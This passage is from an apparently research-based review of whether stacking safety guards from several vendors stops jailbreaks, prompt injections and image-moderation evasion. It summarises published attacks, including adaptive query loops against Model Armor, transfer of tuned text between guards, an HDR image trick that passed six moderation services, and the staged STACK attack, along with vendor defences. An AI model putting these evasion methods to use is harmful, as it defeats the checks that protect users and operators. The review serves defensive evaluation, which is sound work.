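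PRP, another attack in the same comparison, had the opposite pattern. It had earlier worked on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro as guards. With PRP prefixes added, Llama Guard 3 cleared fewer requests (51, down from 61), but Google's service cleared more (164, up from 123). An attacker who judged PRP by its results on the open guard would have discarded the method that worked best on Google's service.

### Querying Google's Model Armor directly

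An attacker who can query a service doesn't need attacks developed on another guard to transfer to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested Google's hosted guard Model Armor and three open detectors in front of AI agents. Each attack planted an instruction in material the agent would read, such as a calendar entry, to make the agent do something its user had not asked for. A language model proposed wordings, received the guard's verdict and confidence score along with the agent's response, and tried again, up to 800 times.

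The table shows how often the agent carried out the planted task. PIGuard is an open detector of prompt injections.

| Model running the agent | No guard | Model Armor (hosted) | Prompt Guard | ProtectAI | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 90% | 94% | 90% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 56% | 75% | 81% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 82% | 99% | 94% | 61% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 96% | 82% | 95% | 94% | 64% |

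Model Armor reduced the success rate by 10 to 19 percentage points. Although its weights are private, it was not clearly stronger than the open detectors, since PIGuard stopped more attacks with every model. Depending on the model, the median successful attack needed 22 to 76 queries with Model Armor and 13 to 58 without a guard. The ProtectAI column leaves out some tasks, which may explain why one of its figures is higher than the figure without a guard.

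These rates describe the guard and the agent together, so Model Armor's own miss rate could be higher than the rates in the table. With GPT-5 Mini, most of the resistance came from GPT-5 Mini itself rather than from Model Armor.

Nasr and colleagues point out that many successful instructions looked harmless. A guard cannot recognise an instruction to send a short email as dangerous unless it knows what the user wanted. Stricter guards would block more of these instructions but also more legitimate ones. Model Armor already lowered the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points.

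The researchers ran a separate search for each combination of guard and model, so the experiment shows a shared weakness but gives no transfer rate.

### Hosted image services

Tests of image moderation come closer to measuring joint evasion, because researchers have sent the same altered images to several vendors. In July 2026, *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch on 1,000 pornographic images. The attacks were simple changes that anyone could make with an image editor, and they used no surrogate model or tuning to a particular service. The table shows each service's attack success rate among the images it had originally flagged.

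| Change to the image | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Inverted colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Random black and white dots | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

The figures for dots depend on how much damage to the picture the researchers allowed. These come from a middle setting.

Inverting the colours got about 423 flagged images past Amazon's service but only about 62 past Google's, so at most about 62 images that both services had flagged could have got past both. For the dots, the totals are consistent with anything from almost no overlap to nearly complete overlap. Results for one type of content may not apply to others. Inverted colours worked 34.7 percent of the time on OpenAI's service when the images included violence and self-harm. Amazon's Rekognition is a separate product from Bedrock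 Guardrails, the company's guard for chatbots, so the Rekognition results don't show whether the attacks would work on that service.

One attack did get the same files past every service tested. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sexual images that services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba all flagged in their ordinary form. Some image formats store a standard picture along with data for reconstructing a brighter version on newer screens. The researchers used this data to turn a harmless standard picture into an unrelated explicit one. All 100 files passed all six services, and preparing them required no queries.

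The attack evaded every service, but each one received the harmless picture and judged it correctly, so the result doesn't reveal a shared flaw in the classifiers. Text guards similarly clear a harmful request that arrives as an image they can't read. A seventh service that reads only the standard picture would not help. The attack depends on the platform keeping the extra data and on the viewer having a suitable screen. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the two versions of each image before approving it. They reported the problem to the affected vendors, and one large social media platform confirmed it, rated it as high severity and paid a reward. The other reports were still under review when the paper appeared in November 2026.

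### What vendors can withhold

A vendor can make a service harder to copy by returning verdicts without scores. According to *ADS-C* (2026), a model trained on a classifier's probabilities copies it much more effectively than one trained on its labels alone. But customers also use the scores, for example to set their own thresholds or send doubtful cases to a human. Withholding scores is also only a partial defence, since the word ranking that Hackett and colleagues took from an open detector still helped slightly against Microsoft's detector.

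Query limits slow down both copying and trial and error. But to stop the attacks on Model Armor, a limit would have to take effect within a few dozen attempts, and an ordinary customer may send far more texts than that in a minute. A vendor could instead look for many similar texts from one account. That might catch someone rewording a single request, but Huang and colleagues trained their copies on varied texts, which this check would miss. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts.

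Yao and colleagues recommend monitoring for suspicious sequences of queries, withholding or obscuring answers to them, and changing the guard's policy over time. They did not test any of these measures. Regular policy changes would make a stolen copy less accurate, but they would also make a customer's tests of the service outdated.

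## What a second guard from another vendor adds

A second guard can help a great deal even if it shares some of the first guard's failures. In the invented example of 200 harmful requests, an attack tuned on guard A got 160 past A, 46 past guard B and 40 past both. Blocking every request that either guard flags therefore cuts the attack's success rate from 80 to 20 percent.

Unrelated failures would have given a rate of 0.80 × 0.23, or 18.4 percent, so the failures in the example are slightly correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. If two guards clear shares $a$ and $b$ of the same texts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, then

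$$J = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

Here $\rho$ is about 0.10. It adds 1.6 percentage points to joint evasion, which is little compared with the 60 points that B removes.

The same correlation raises joint evasion by a larger factor when both guards are strong. If each guard misses 10 percent of attacked texts, 1 percent get past both when the misses are uncorrelated. That rate nearly doubles to 1.9 percent at a correlation of 0.10 and reaches 5.5 percent at 0.50.

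The benefit also depends on which guard the operator already has. Adding B to A cuts successful attacks from 160 to 40, but adding A to B cuts them only from 46 to 40, because the attacker prepared these texts to get past A. If the operator instead blocked requests only when both guards flagged them, 166 of the 200 would get through, more than with A alone.

### Two real guards on the same attacks

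Wang and colleagues ran several guards on the same attacked requests, so their results put a limit on how many requests could have got past both guards in any pair. The table pairs Meta's original Llama Guard with the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Both guards checked requests before they reached the chatbot Vicuna-13B.

| Attack | Past Llama Guard | Past WildGuard | Past both (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
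| Human-written jailbreaks | 56.3% | 3.3% | 0–3.3% |
| AutoDAN (automated search) | 75.0% | 2.0% | 0–2.0% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 85.0% | 49.0% | 34.0–49.0% |
| Requests in Bengali | 95.2% | 79.7% | 74.9–79.7% |
| ActorAttack (spread over a conversation) | 96.7% | 75.7% | 72.4–75.7% |

Adding WildGuard to Llama Guard would have stopped nearly all of the first two attacks. But adding Llama Guard to WildGuard would have gained at most 3.3 points on those two attacks, and at most 15 points on any attack in the table.

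Neither guard caught many of the Bengali requests, and together they would still have missed about three quarters of them. GuardReasoner, a research guard that reasons step by step before giving its verdict, missed only 34.9 percent of the same requests. For this attack, an operator would need a second guard that handles Bengali well, which a guard from a different vendor may not do.

Choosing another guard helps less against ActorAttack, since GuardReasoner also missed 74.0 percent of those attacks. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard and two detectors that examine the chatbot's internal computations each passed at least 98.5 percent of ActorAttack conversations. If all three received the same conversations, more than 95 percent got past all of them. However, only about 16 percent of the attacks succeeded even without a guard, so most of the conversations that got through did no harm.

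In the same experiment, adding the detector GradSafe to Llama Guard would have blocked more AutoDAN attacks but could have prevented few additional harmful answers. Llama Guard passed 3 percent of GCG attacks and 21 percent of AutoDAN attacks, while GradSafe passed 77 and 4 percent. Together they would pass at most 3 percent of GCG attacks and 4 percent of AutoDAN attacks. But GradSafe on its own changed the rate of harmful answers by no more than one percentage point for any attack, so nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway.

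### A combination of five guards

Huang and colleagues built and tested a combined guard called EGuard. It passes the verdicts of the five guards in their transfer test, including Llama Guard 3 and Google's service, to a set of decision trees trained to give a final verdict. The table shows how many of 300 harmful requests got through. The PAP attack rewrites a request in persuasive terms, and DualBreach, the researchers' own attack, rewrites and tunes it.

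| Attack | Llama Guard 3 alone | Google's service alone | EGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 61 | 123 | 41 |
| GCG | 38 | 134 | 9 |
| PAP | 230 | 97 | 206 |
| DualBreach | 284 | 129 | 264 |

EGuard beat Llama Guard 3 on every row, but on the two strongest attacks it did much worse than one of the guards it combines. Google's service flagged 171 of the 300 DualBreach prompts, so blocking every prompt that any guard flagged would have let through at most 129, while EGuard let through 264. EGuard's training gave Llama Guard 3 full weight whenever that guard was right and used the others only when that guard was wrong, which probably led the trees to override Google's service in most disagreements.

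Huang and colleagues point out that one poor detector can raise the whole system's false alarm rate under the simpler rule, which gave them a reason to avoid it. But their comparison covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether EGuard's more cautious approach lowered the false alarm rate or just discarded correct verdicts.

Another experiment used Llama Guard 3 twice, to check both the requests and GPT-4's answers. With up to 40 queries allowed per request, adding the check on answers lowered DualBreach's success rate only from 91 to 90 percent, though the average successful attack took 3.2 queries instead of 2.2. The second check did more against PAP, whose success rate fell from 80 to 67 percent.

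Evidence that mixing developers helps comes from a related field, the detection of hidden backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that combinations of detectors from several competing teams predicted backdoors better than combinations from a single team in both rounds analysed. In one round, five detectors from three teams did almost as well as all 17. In the other, the analysts grouped detectors by how similar their outputs were, and the resulting selection had equal numbers from each team even though they hadn't planned this, so detectors from the same team tended to resemble each other. However, the test models were fixed in advance, and nobody was adjusting a backdoor to get past the combination.

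### False alarms and delay

Blocking a request when either guard flags it can raise false alarms as well as detections. If each guard flags 4 percent of harmless requests, the pair flags between 4 and 8 percent, and 7.8 percent if their errors are unrelated. Operators want the guards' errors on harmful texts to be unrelated, but unrelated errors on harmless texts nearly double the false alarms in this example. A fair test compares the pair with a single guard whose threshold is strict enough to produce the same number of false alarms.

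Testing guards separately can give badly wrong estimates of how they will perform together. Alotaibi and Ahmed set four of their seven safeguards to block 1 percent of a set of ordinary instructions. From each safeguard's separate results, they estimated that the full stack would refuse 60 percent of their harmless test requests, but it refused 83 percent. The estimates also tended to understate how many attacks would get through.

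Only the guard model in that stack made a large difference against the main attack. Used alone, the perturbation aggregator cut the attack's success rate from 74 to 65 percent, and the other five layers had no measurable effect on their own.

Merging detectors can reduce false alarms compared with pooling their alarms. In *CAITLYN* (2026), a system for catching prompt injections, separate detectors together flagged 6.8 percent of harmless inputs. Merging them into two model calls reduced this to 3.2 percent and lowered detection by at most 2.2 percentage points. Both versions took about five seconds per inspection. The detectors were parts of one system, so someone who buys finished guards from two companies may not be able to get the same reduction.

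A second guard sometimes adds few false alarms. Leong found that GPT-4o mini, a general OpenAI model used as a second check, flagged 41 of 49 requests whose tuned suffixes had got them past a small encoder, but only 0.7 percent of 1,000 harmless prompts.

Delay depends more on the kind of guard than on the number of guards. Most of the guards that Wang and colleagues timed added no more than half a second, but GuardReasoner was among the slowest. Two guards can check the same request at the same time, so that the user waits only for the slower one. A guard that checks the reply has to wait for the chatbot to finish, but it may raise fewer false alarms. WildGuard flagged more than 10 percent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench when it read only the requests, and less than 5 percent when it also read the replies.

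An operator who limits the second guard's output to save time can disable it by accident. Leong limited three reasoning models from OpenAI and Google to 16 tokens of output. Their hidden reasoning used up the allowance, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. Attacked prompts needed a larger allowance than harmless ones. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time on harmless prompts, and about 117 on attacked ones. Software that reads an empty answer as a low risk score would then clear the texts that the second guard was meant to catch.

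### An attacker who can test both guards

The transfer rate describes texts that already exist. An attacker who can submit texts to both guards can keep looking for one that both clear. Let $V(x)$ be all the versions of request $x$ that keep its harmful meaning. This attacker's best possible joint evasion rate is

$$J^* = \frac{|\{x \in H : \text{A and B both clear some } x' \in V(x)\}|}{|H|}$$

A low transfer rate puts no upper limit on $J^*$, because it is measured on only the one version of each request that the attacker made for A.

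Suppose the attacker in the example can make ten versions of each of the 160 requests that got past A. All ten get past A, and each has an independent 25 percent chance of getting past B. At least one version then gets past both guards for $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94 percent, of the 160 requests. Joint evasion rises from 20 to about 75 percent, although the transfer rate of each text is still 25 percent. Real versions of one request would tend to fail together against B, so the rise would be smaller, but the 25 percent transfer rate doesn't rule it out.

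Leong tested a similar case with two classifiers whose weights the attacker had. The attack aimed to get a text past the first classifier while keeping the two scores close enough that a monitor comparing them would not flag it. Both scores ended below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts (55 percent). The classifiers were saved copies of one DeBERTa model, and texts tuned on a single copy had changed another's verdict only 7 percent of the time. Some of the 11 successes may have been ordinary misses, but the gap between 7 and 55 percent suggests how much an attacker can gain by preparing for both classifiers.

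The attack could not always keep both scores down. In a related test, it stalled on 70 percent of prompts for one pair of classifiers and 30 percent for another, because progress against the first classifier widened the gap between the two scores. This result holds for one way of setting the attacker's goal, and an attack with a different goal might not stall.

These models were nearly identical, which should be the easiest case for the attacker. No published experiment appears to tune text against dedicated guards from two vendors at once and report how often it gets past both.

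### STACK

McKenzie and colleagues tested STACK on a system built around Alibaba's chatbot Qwen3-14B. One guard checked requests and another checked replies. Both ran on Google's Gemma 2, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted with instructions and worked examples. The experiment therefore did not test how guards from two vendors handle the same request.

The system was strong against attacks not designed for it. On ClearHarm, a set of requests for severely dangerous information with no innocent use, three known attacks succeeded 0 percent of the time. The thresholds favoured the defence because the researchers let the system refuse 15 percent of harmless queries, which they considered too many for most real products. With the same 15 percent allowance, known attacks got through versions of the system built from WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma.

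STACK attacks each stage separately and then combines the results. In the main version, the attacker had no access to the weights but could see which stage had blocked each attempt, and so could work on one stage at a time instead of searching for a complete attack at once. This version succeeded on 71 percent of the ClearHarm requests. The preparation took 507 H100 GPU-hours, or about three weeks on a single chip.

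The version of the attack prepared on a stand-in system, whose guards ran on Qwen3, succeeded on 33 percent of requests and took only 15 hours of computing. To save time, the researchers picked the best candidates by testing them against the target's individual guards, which gave them slightly more access than a true no-access attacker would have. They argue that an attacker could make the same choice by testing candidates on the whole system.

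That 33 percent is some of the better evidence that text tuned against one vendor's guard can also fool another's, at least when both guards are general instruction-following models. It is also a reason to doubt that adding a Qwen3 guard to the Gemma 2 guards would have stopped those particular texts, though the researchers did not test that combination.

Layering still weakened the attack, because the additions needed to mislead the guards made the chatbot's answers less useful. Even with the guards switched off, STACK succeeded less often than persuasive rewriting alone. The transferred version also depended on misleading text at the end of the reply, so a guard that checks the reply as the chatbot writes it would reach the harmful content first. The researchers could not get a version with the misleading text at the start to transfer.

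Their recommendations follow from how the attack works:

- Make every refusal look the same, whether a guard or the chatbot produced it.
- Run all the stages even after one has flagged the request, so that the response time gives nothing away.
- Keep the guards, and close relatives of them, out of public releases and moderation services.
- Build guards that differ from likely surrogates, for example by training them on private data or starting from an unpublished model.

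The first two would make a staged attack harder but do nothing against text prepared elsewhere. The last two address transfer, which the researchers expect to be harder to prevent.

### Higher costs and false comfort

One argument for using guards from several vendors is that they create extra work for an attacker. An attacker who tunes text on one guard must either rely on it transferring to the others or find a way to test them, and the evidence from optimised suffixes suggests that transfer often fails. STACK succeeded less than half as often when it was prepared on a stand-in as when it was prepared on the target itself. Extra attempts also give an operator more chances to notice an attack, provided somebody is monitoring for them.

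The case against relying on a second guard draws on research on redundant safety systems, which Alotaibi and Ahmed apply to guards. The reliability of such a system depends on how often its parts fail together, and an attacker can look for weaknesses they share. For example, adding more detectors of the kind that Hackett and colleagues tested would have raised costs without stopping text hidden in an emoji. Relying on a second guard becomes dangerous if an operator loosens thresholds or skips testing on the assumption that another guard will catch the rest.

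A second guard from another vendor helps most against an attacker who prepared for one guard and doesn't know about the other. It helps much less against a method that neither guard can handle, and its value against an attacker who can query both is largely unmeasured. An operator can check how much a candidate second guard would help against known attacks by running it on the texts that the first guard missed.

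The case for diversity is also weaker when anyone can download the second guard, as is usually the case. Most of the dedicated guards in these experiments are free to download, so an attacker who guesses the pair can test attacks against both as often as they like without being noticed. A private guard prevents this, but the operator then has to rely on the vendor, or on tests of a service that may change, to know how well it works.
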